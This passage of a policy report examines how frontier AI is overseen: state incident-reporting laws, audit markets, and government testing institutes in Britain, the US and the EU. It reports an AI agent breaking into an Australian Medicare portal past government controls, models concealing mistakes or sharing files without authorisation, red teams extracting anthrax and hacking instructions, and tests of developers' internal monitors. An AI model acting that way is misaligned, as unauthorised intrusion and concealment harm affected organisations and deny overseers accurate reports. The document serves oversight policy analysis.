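However, neither deadline would probably have applied, even if the portal had been in Chicago. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, defines a critical safety incident in four ways:

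- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

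California's definition is almost identical. The Medicare agent injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It bypassed the Australian government's controls, but there is no sign that it deceived OpenAI. So an AI agent can break into a government computer without causing what these laws call a critical safety incident.

A high threshold keeps out trivial reports, which is why the California Report started with a narrow set of harms. But the Medicare intrusion is the kind of near miss that aviation regulators collect, because the same behaviour on a more sensitive system could have done serious harm. Lawmakers could cover it by adding a fifth category for any model that enters an outside organisation's computers without permission. This category would be fairly easy to apply because it depends on what the model did, not on how much worse the outcome could have been.

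In a case like this one, the laws also require developers to report to the wrong organisations. A developer in Illinois reports to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, but the organisation with the vulnerable system most urgently needs to know. Only the 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life might bring in anyone closer to the problem.

OpenAI has also voluntarily accepted some stricter deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* covers an earlier incident that OpenAI was slow to disclose. The company said that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, which gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it. The Medicare case may not have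 been serious enough to meet that rule, since Australian officials rated its impact as low, and it may have fallen outside the EU's remit because the server was Australian.

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, six days after the email to Australia. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, but it set no timetable for a third track of complex cases. This leaves no deadline for the incidents that matter most to outsiders. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) adds that the complex track is meant particularly for cases that involve third parties and would have included the Hugging Face attack.

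OpenAI published six reports with the framework, on incidents such as models concealing mistakes or sharing files without authorisation. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* noted that the announcement did not appear to mention the Medicare case, although OpenAI had known about it for at least a month. OpenAI warned against treating the six reports as evidence of how common such behaviour is. The company selected the reports, so the warning is right, and a regulator can't use them to judge whether the problem is growing. A regulator would need OpenAI to publish the number of incidents and the number of agent runs it searched.

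The Australian government also made mistakes. OpenAI had sent its email to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day, and nobody read the email for about 36 hours. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, but Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the intrusion until 19 September. A senior official also planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without the government's agreement. He had a fair reason, since publicity about an unrepaired weakness can attract attackers, but that reason was weaker once the portal was offline. The public did not hear about the intrusion until Albanese announced it later that month.

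A better system would give developers three separate duties. They would warn the affected organisation within a day or two, through a contact the government had set up in advance, and tell the regulator within days. They could wait for the repair before publishing an account, but would have to meet a set deadline. OpenAI's long investigation was a reason to delay the public account, but not the warning to the affected organisation.

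### Private regulators with public licences

Incident reports and system cards depend on someone being able to check the developer's account. Governments struggle to hire enough people who can do this. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that private companies do much of the work under government supervision.

Under their scheme, elected governments first decide what result they want. To take an invented example, a government might require that agents enter outside computers without permission in fewer than one in ten million runs. Private regulators then devise ways to achieve that result, such as monitoring software or test requirements, and apply to the government for a licence. Each AI developer must buy regulation from a licensed regulator of its choice. The government checks whether each regulator's clients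 are achieving the result, and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients keep missing it.

This scheme is meant to get around the pacing problem. The public goal can stay the same for years while private regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, without a legislature having to vote on each improvement. Private regulators can also pay technical staff more than a ministry can. Unlike self-regulation, the scheme leaves the choice of goal to people voters can remove.

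A scheme that judges private regulators by their results works only if the government can measure those results. Intrusions by agents are frequent enough to count, at least if developers log them honestly. Pandemics caused by AI would be too rare to show which regulators prevent them best. For the rarest and worst risks, the government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which would mean hiring the experts that the scheme was supposed to let it do without.

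The other worry is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Credit-rating agencies are the usual cautionary example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

A licence can counter this temptation, but probably less effectively in frontier AI than elsewhere. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each client is worth $2 million in future profit to an auditor, and an auditor who reports a serious failure loses the client half the time. Reporting the failure then costs the auditor $1 million on average. An auditor who hides it risks losing its licence and therefore all its clients.

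| Number of clients | Value of the licence | Chance of getting caught that makes honesty pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $100 million | More than 1% |
| 5 | $10 million | More than 10% |
| 1 | $2 million | More than 50% |

An accountancy firm with hundreds of clients could lose a lot of business if it were caught covering up for one of them. An auditor of frontier models has less to lose, because there are so few developers that it might have five clients or fewer. To keep that auditor honest, a government supervisor would need to catch a far larger share of dishonest reports, or be able to impose heavy fines on top of the lost business.

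No American law yet creates such a market. The closest proposal is a federal discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act". According to DLA Piper (2026), the draft would have the federal government license independent verification organisations and require large frontier developers to hire one for their audits. Virginia has asked its officials to study whether a similar system would work.

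### The first compulsory audits

From January 2028, an Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls. The law does not create a licence. The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but the developer chooses whom to hire.

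To protect the auditor's independence, the Senate's version of the bill bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars the developer from making any payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. Its report must describe the method, name the people involved and disclose any conflicts of interest.

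But the developer can also impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on the company's premises and restricting notes and copies. These rules may well be necessary, since a leak could help a rival or a hostile government, but they would also make it harder for the auditor to defend its conclusions if the developer later disputed them.

The scope of the audit is not entirely clear. Levi and colleagues say it covers the law's obligations in general, while Wilson Sonsini says it covers the requirements for the safety framework. If the narrower reading is right, an auditor might never check whether the developer reported its incidents on time.

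On either reading, the auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, not whether the model is safe. A developer that promises only a brief test for help with biological weapons, and runs it, can get a clean report for a dangerous model. The audit would still be useful because, in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, the auditor would give an independent answer, provided the framework was clear enough to audit.

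### California's voluntary version

The two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 do almost the reverse. They regulate the auditors but don't make anyone hire them.

SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria, by January 2028, for designating independent verification organisations. Applicants must show that they can assess the risks of AI systems, employ people with enough technical expertise, and can manage conflicts of interest. A developer may pay a verification organisation at market rates, but the payment terms can't depend on the findings. The final text, as reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lists grounds on which the agency can suspend or end a designation, including misleading audit reports, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. The agency must also review its criteria regularly, so the system can adapt without new legislation.

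The bill states that no developer has to undergo an independent evaluation. Its author, Jerry McNerney, was therefore generous when he called it, in a California State Senate press release, a "landmark law" that establishes such evaluations.

Earlier drafts of the law gave developers a strong reason to volunteer for outside checks. In one version, a company sued for injury could defend itself by showing that a designated body had certified its model. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the company had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

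Legislators were probably right to remove the shield from lawsuits. A developer that could buy such protection would have had reason to seek out the most lenient certifier, and the people harmed by a mistake would have borne the losses. But without the shield, a company gains little from volunteering beyond a better reputation and perhaps some help in court. If legislators want developers to use the system, they will have to offer a safer incentive or make audits compulsory. The bill passed the Assembly 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), so they may have the support to go further.

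The companion law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the full rules. An auditor may not check its own work, such as by auditing a system it helped to build. It may not assign anyone who held a responsible job in the relevant area at the client within the past year, and no individual may negotiate for a job with the client during the audit.

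An earlier draft of the law would also have stopped auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version dropped this, so an auditor can give a developer a favourable report and start discussing a job there within days. Most auditors will behave properly, but the longer ban would have been useful in a field with so few experts and such high salaries.

The best part of AB 1405 is its list of what an audit report must contain. The auditor has to report the results, anything within the scope that it did not assess, and any material gaps in its evidence or access. This is much of what an account of a red-team exercise should include, and it would let a reader tell a thorough audit from a hurried one. However, only the company that commissioned the audit is entitled to the report. The company does not have to publish it, and the auditor does not have to send it to the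 state.

Illinois's first audits are due a year before California's register has to open, so the first auditors will start work before either state has a system for removing bad ones.

### Voluntary audits and resident evaluators

Six companies have also promised to accept audits without a statute requiring them. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

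The accord covers companies based anywhere in the United States, which no state law does as directly, and it could start sooner than the Illinois audits. If a company refused an auditor, journalists and shareholders could quote the promise it made in the accord. But a company that received a damaging report could leave the accord.

Anthropic and OpenAI have made a more unusual promise, to embed third-party evaluators inside their companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this as the first of three steps for slowing AI development. Anthropic committed to the step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it.

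An embedded evaluator could see much more than a yearly auditor or a red team with two weeks' access. It could watch a model during training, examine agents the company uses only internally, and read the logs when something goes wrong. If an evaluator at OpenAI had seen the internal record of the Medicare intrusion on 12 August, it might have asked why nobody had told the Australians.

Whether that would have changed anything depends on what the evaluator could do next. An evaluator who can speak only to the company's managers is little more than an adviser. The evaluator would need the right to alert a regulator or the affected organisation without the company's permission, and protection from dismissal for doing so. People who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to share their assumptions. American bank supervisors, who have long stationed examiners inside the largest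 banks, face the same problem and can reduce it by rotating the examiners. But bank examiners work for the government, which pays them and can act on what they find.

### After a bad report

The state laws are weakest on what happens when an auditor finds that a developer has failed.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, for large frontier developers | No |
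| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The developer | The developer |
| Who approves the auditor? | Nobody in advance | A state agency keeps the register and designates verifiers |
| Who receives the report? | The developer, then the state and the public in redacted form | The developer |
| What follows a bad report? | The attorney general may sue over the breaches | The laws specify nothing |

In Illinois, the auditor must explain each departure from the law and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer chooses what to redact, on grounds such as trade secrets and security, but must describe and justify the redactions. The attorney general therefore has to decide whether to sue after reading a copy that the developer has redacted.

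The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The smallest companies that the audit rule covers have annual revenue of $500 million, of which $3 million is 0.6%. For the leading developers, the share is far smaller. Developers may worry more about bad publicity, especially if customers or insurers start to read the audits. But the audit rule does not require a developer to delay a release while it corrects a fault.

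Legislators could strengthen this system while keeping private auditors. They could require the auditor to send the full report to the attorney general on the day the developer receives it, so that redactions apply only to the public copy. They could also give the developer a deadline for correcting each serious failure and have the same auditor check the correction.

They could also change who chooses the auditor. In the example above, the developer could dismiss an auditor for an embarrassing report, so an honest auditor risked losing business. If the state assigned auditors for fixed terms, an auditor would lose little by reporting a failure, even if it had few clients. Developers could still fund the audits. Illinois already plans to divide the cost of administering its law among the large developers, and it could pay auditors from a similar levy. The state would then need officials who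 could judge auditors' competence and understand their reports.

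## Whether government testing institutes have access, independence and power

A state that relies on private auditors still needs its own experts to judge whether those auditors are good. Britain, the United States and the European Union each employ such experts in a public body. Britain's AISI and the US's CAISI are testing institutes, while the EU's AI Office is a regulator that can also test models. The table compares the three bodies as of the start of December 2026.

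| | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A research organisation inside a ministry, with no statute | A unit of the Commerce Department, created by the executive | The EU AI Act |
| Staff and budget | More than 100 technical staff, about £66 million a year | $10 million a year, no permanent head | More than 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom work on frontier models |
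| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | Can demand access to models on the EU market |
| Publication | Publishes much of its work | Had stopped publishing by August 2026 | Has a legal duty to protect trade secrets |
| After a bad result | Tells the developer and ministers | Tells the developer and other agencies | Can require changes, restrict or withdraw the model, and seek fines |

### How AISI works without a statute

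The British government announced AISI in November 2023 in a policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), and did not ask Parliament for an Act to establish it. The institute could therefore start work quickly, but ministers can also change it quickly. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

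AISI is well funded by the standards of the field. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100, many of whom took a pay cut to join. Some came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their knowledge of how those companies work is useful, but some may also have friends there or hope to go back.

Developers give AISI their models before release under voluntary agreements. A New York Times reporter watched AISI's red team send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it explained how to make anthrax (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*). The team had previously got hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours, and had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. AISI passes its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. *Britain's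 AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released.

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a "constructive partner" to developers, and they have good reason to treat it as one, since they get advice from skilled attackers with no criminal intent. Some frontier companies have let it attack their internal monitors as well as their models. These monitors are the systems a company uses to watch its own AI for misbehaviour, and the Institute published early lessons from this work in July 2026. Few legislators writing a testing duty in 2023 would have thought to include these monitors.

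AISI publishes quickly. Its results on Mythos Preview came out six days after Anthropic announced the model. At the time, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to it. But Mint reports that AISI staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, and the public cannot see how many findings stay private. Some secrecy is necessary until the developer has fixed a weakness, but if AISI publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it found no problems or found serious ones and told only the developer.

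### The interruption of autumn 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and gave it only to approved partners. According to a Financial Times report summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic did not submit the model to AISI, although it gave similar American organisations access. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests.

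Anthropic did not explain the decision to ITPro. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter in which AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. AISI had recently published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by the previous version, Mythos 5, but there is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating. A release limited to Americans is a simpler explanation, particularly since the US government had restricted exports of Mythos 5 in June. Still, an institute with no right to access has to consider how each critical report will affect its access for the next test.

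On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official defended it by saying "they're American companies" and said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

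If that was true, the policy had not always kept AISI out. The Cabinet Office told ITPro in early September that AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The time left after American agencies finish may therefore matter most to AISI. Suppose a developer completes a model 35 days before its planned release. If American agencies take 30 days and nobody else may start until they finish, AISI gets five days instead of the 35 it would have if both tested at once. Five days may be enough to run existing benchmarks, but probably not to build a new attack, repeat it and check the developer's fix.

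On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days. The government has confirmed only that AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1. If AISI also lost access to the models launched on 22 September, it got them nearly three weeks after their launch, too late for its tests to influence their release.

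Narayan credited talks with the US government and the developers, including a gathering that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. Diplomacy worked much faster than legislation could have. But he sounded less sure that the arrangement would last when he answered a question about access, according to The Indian Express. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

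### The November letter

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote that they believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain". They wrote on 29 November, and Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day.

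The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes two of their reasons. The first is that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, so the prospect of models improving themselves without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The second is that AISI knew of no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, citing Politico, adds that signs of this self-improvement might appear only after it had begun.

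If that is right, testing finished models is not enough, and AISI has no legal right to access even those. An institute would also need to know, while a company is still developing its next model, how much of the company's research its AI already does and how well people check that work.

The letter is some evidence of AISI's independence, since its directors gave the Prime Minister alarming news and he had it published within a day. But the warning also supported his call for an international agreement on AI, so a letter that criticised his policies would be a better test.

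AISI is also close to the government through its leadership. Jade Leung, who previously worked at OpenAI, has served as both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser, according to the AI Security Institute. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. Such appointments get technical knowledge to ministers quickly, but they make it harder for AISI to criticise a policy that one of its leaders may have helped to write.

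AISI's relations with Parliament are more distant. In a September letter published by the UK Parliament, a Commons committee complained that AISI had gone almost two months without confirming a meeting the committee had requested, and had then offered a date when members would be away.

### What a statute could and could not secure

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Ritchie concedes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the argument for this relied heavily on hypothetical capabilities at the time. He thinks those capabilities are now real, because Mythos has found thousands of new security vulnerabilities. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, the chair of the Commons science committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face attack. Stuart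 Harvey, the chief executive of a software company, argued in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there.

The government has so far preferred to spend money and coordinate. Burnham is setting up and will chair a Cabinet committee on AI. The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but 10 Downing Street did not say how much of this would go to AISI.

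People who want AISI on a "statutory footing" may mean any of four things. An Act could secure its existence and budget and make it report to Parliament. It could require developers to hand over their models. It could let AISI publish without permission from a minister or a company. It could give someone the power to stop a release. Parliament could enact any of these without the others, and the first would not prevent a repeat of what happened in September.

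Even a legal duty to hand over models would have limits, because most of the developers are American. If the US government used export controls to forbid Anthropic from sharing a model abroad, Anthropic could obey both countries only by keeping the model out of Britain. A British Act would protect AISI's access better against a reluctant company than against a determined US government. But the White House reportedly made a request in September, not an order, and a legal duty to AISI would have given a company good reason to refuse.

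Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should make itself useful in ways that rely less on early access to models. It could develop Inspect, its free testing software, into an industry standard, help write the requirements for private firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure, and research ways to verify what AI agents have done. They acknowledge that this would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit, and warn against overstretching its technical staff. The plan is a sensible precaution against losing early access, but it would not give ministers evidence of what an unreleased model can do.

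### CAISI moves closer to the White House

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to let it test their models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025 and recently renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name follows Trump's instruction that federal agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

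CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). If five developers each released four frontier models a year, CAISI could spend at most $500,000 on each model, with nothing left for research. Testing is also getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that testers have to examine every step an AI agent takes, because an agent that books the right flight may have made a huge mistake along the way.

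More money could make a large difference because there are few developers. In its annotations to OpenAI's proposal for compulsory testing, the Institute for Security and Technology suggested that government-run assessments of roughly five companies could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in.

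CAISI used to publish some of its evaluations. In May it released an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in July it released one of Kimi K3, written with AISI. Both models are open-weight, so CAISI could test them without permission and did not risk losing access by criticising them. In the U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd linked the DeepSeek work to helping American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. By August members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing.

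Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, had already reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross's office reportedly asked companies to keep their models from AISI.

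Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think moving closer to the President could bring CAISI more influence and money. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Both sides could be right, because an official who works for the President's advisers is more likely to get a dangerous result read but less able to contradict those advisers in public. If CAISI still published its evaluations, outsiders could at least check whether policy followed the evidence.

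### A classified test under Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It set up a voluntary process that the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes in detail:

1. A small group of national security officials builds a classified benchmark of advanced hacking ability.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government networks, sets the standard and decides which models meet it. These become "covered frontier models".
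3. The government asks participating developers to let it examine a covered model for up to 30 days before anyone else gets it.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they can prepare their defences.

A developer can decline to take part, and the order gives no official the power to block a release. CBS News reported in September that the administration had not published the framework for carrying out the order.

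There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Its tasks may reveal how the NSA would attack a network, and developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen. But far fewer people can check a classified benchmark for errors, and audits have found serious errors in public ones such as FrontierMath. Developers also can't work out in advance whether their next model will be covered, so they lose the certainty that usually makes a numerical threshold attractive.

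The Federation of American Scientists objects most strongly to the NSA director both setting the standard and applying it, because nobody outside can catch a mistake. The Federation proposes that the Defense Department bring in independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for funding. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

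This seems an easy improvement, although it would add a step to a process that has only 30 days. The centres' independence is also mainly from AI companies. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds some of the centres, and these may be less willing than a university to contradict the NSA's director.

The Federation also complains that no public criteria exist for choosing trusted partners. A bank that gets a powerful hacking model a month early can find its own weaknesses before criminals do, but a bank that the government leaves out cannot tell why it was excluded or what it would have to change to qualify. The Federation wants the government's standards agency to publish criteria based on what each organisation does.

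Developers may feel less free to refuse than the order implies. In June the administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models, and on 26 June OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with officials. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), U.S. senators accepted that the security concerns might be real but warned that "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" decisions could do wider harm. They also said the executive must keep Congress informed when it uses powers Congress delegated to it.

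The American government has a great deal of power over model releases but no settled procedure for using it. The White House can apparently block a release, at least for a few weeks, but CAISI has no such power. Companies do not know which test result would lead to a restriction or how to appeal one.

The arrangements may soon change. Trump has created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The force has 120 days to make recommendations, including on how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Crowell & Moring reports in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that there is support in both parties for compulsory risk frameworks for frontier developers, but that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

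### The EU AI Office

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models without a developer's permission.

The Office can first demand documents and information from the developer. If these do not show whether the developer is complying, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The developer must provide access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, and this access can include the source code.

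If the Office finds a problem, the Commission can ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are requests under the Act, but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer that denies access for an evaluation. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times the largest penalty for a single violation under the Illinois law.

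These powers still leave gaps. Under the Act, a developer can release a model without the Office's approval and answer questions afterwards. Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The duties generally apply only to models placed on the EU market. If no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, as Anthropic told AISI, the AI Office probably had no more right to test it than AISI did.

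Four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use its new powers. Its record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests it will be slow. It opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. At that pace, a case opened in August 2026 would end in 2028, when the model would be long out of date. The power to demand access could matter sooner, because a developer may fix a fault as soon as it knows an evaluation is coming.

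The Commission's independence is also limited. It both regulates and promotes the European AI industry, and it negotiates on trade with the United States, whose senior officials attacked the fine on X. If an AI Office engineer finds a serious fault in an American model, other Commission staff will also consider what a penalty might cost European exporters.

### Candour and compulsion

A developer that works voluntarily with a testing institute may show testers unfinished models, explain odd results and let them attack its internal monitors. If the law required it to cooperate, its lawyers might insist on handing over only what the statute demanded. This is the best argument for AISI's current voluntary arrangement, though it is hard to know how much compulsion would reduce cooperation.

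Whether legally required testing finds more flaws than voluntary testing depends on how many models the institute tests and what share of their flaws it finds. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year, four of which have a serious flaw. Under voluntary agreements, the institute tests 18 models and finds 80% of the flaws in them. When testing is legally required, it tests all 20, but developers share less information and it finds only 60%.

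| | Flawed models tested | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | 4 | 2.4 |
| Voluntary, neither withheld model flawed | 4 | 3.2 |
| Voluntary, one withheld model flawed | 3 | 2.4 |
| Voluntary, both withheld models flawed | 2 | 1.6 |

Under a voluntary system, developers may be most tempted to withhold the models that worry them, or that their government considers most sensitive. An institute that tests 90% of releases can therefore still miss half of the danger. The system would usually do better if developers withheld models at random. Mythos 5.1 had relaxed safeguards and only approved partners could use it, so it was the kind of model that a testing institute would most want to see.

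The example covers only the number of flaws found. Under either system, finding a flaw helps only if somebody fixes it. AISI has to rely on the developer to do that, while the AI Office can require it. That power might more than make up for finding fewer flaws.

Governments can combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, as American aviation does. Airlines and pilots must report accidents and certain serious incidents. Since 1976, pilots have also been able to report smaller mistakes in confidence to NASA, which cannot punish them. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise an unintentional violation that a pilot reports promptly in this way. NASA hears about many errors that pilots would probably hide from the regulator.

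A law could set a minimum level of cooperation that does not depend on AI developers' goodwill. Developers would have to tell the institute about each new frontier model, give it a fixed period before release to test the model with its safeguards off, and answer its questions about the results. Further access, such as to internal monitors or early research, would remain voluntary, and the institute could promise not to share what it learned that way with a regulator unless the information revealed an imminent danger.

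This promise would be easier to believe from AISI than from the AI Office, whose staff can both test a model and start a case against its developer. It would also be easier to keep if a separate body enforced the law, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed for Britain. But AISI already works with Britain's security agencies, and a minister who learned of an alarming result might not feel bound by the institute's promise. Parliament would therefore need to write the protection into the same Act as the duty.

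## What oversight costs, and who pays

A government that requires tests, audits and reports imposes costs even when the evidence it gets is useful. Companies pay some of these costs and pass part of them on to customers. Taxpayers pay for the officials, and a test that goes wrong can harm outsiders. The costs fall into five main kinds, and frequently revising the rules lowers some and raises others.

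| Cost | Who pays first | Effect of revising the rules often |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and staff | Companies, and taxpayers for officials | Falls if officials drop useless duties |
| Delay before release | Developers and their customers | Falls if officials shorten tests that add little |
| Duplicated duties | Companies active in several jurisdictions | Rises if each jurisdiction revises separately |
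| Uncertainty | Companies, especially small ones | Rises, because everyone has to learn each new version |
| Hazards created by testing | Outside organisations and people | Rises if revisions need more tests, though testers can learn from accidents |

### The EU's forecast

The most detailed official figures are for the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated that compliance would cost €100 million to €500 million in total by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI. Verifying compliance could add another 2–5%. A company that spent €200,000 developing software to screen job applicants might pay up to €20,000 more. The Commission expected 5–15% of AI applications to be high-risk, and the others would have no compulsory costs.

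The impact assessment estimated that a single application would cost €6,000–7,000 up front and €5,000–8,000 a year, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal reviewer, at first gave the assessment a negative opinion in *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*.

Legislators changed the law after these forecasts were made. The assessment forecast that the EU would need five full-time staff. By 2025 the AI Office had more than 125, largely because legislators had added rules for general-purpose models, and the Omnibus proposal estimated that its new tasks would require another 53.

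### A dispute over €30 billion

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation (2021), a technology-policy think tank, published a far higher estimate of more than €30 billion by 2025. The estimate relied on a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two partners did for the Commission. That study found that compliance could add 17% to the cost of a high-risk system.

According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the Center had probably multiplied this 17% by an upper estimate of all AI investment from 2021 to 2025. CEPS objected that the main duties would apply to only about 10% of systems. The 17% was also an estimate for a company that did nothing the law required, but most companies already do some of it, such as checking that their software is accurate.

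Correcting only for the 10% share reduces €30 billion to about €3 billion over five years, or €600 million a year. The Commission's 2021 summary does not specify whether its range of €100–500 million was annual, but a 2025 Commission document treats it as annual. If the range is annual, the corrected figure is only slightly above the top of it.

The Center also warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one product that needed a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for controlling how a company makes its products. CEPS had estimated €193,000–330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. CEPS called the Center's figure too high because many companies already have such a system, but a company starting with nothing could spend about €400,000 by the end of its first year.

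In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's paper, defended including this cost. Commission staff replied that including it would be "misleading", because most companies that make AI systems already had one. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that the paper had "largely overstated" the costs.

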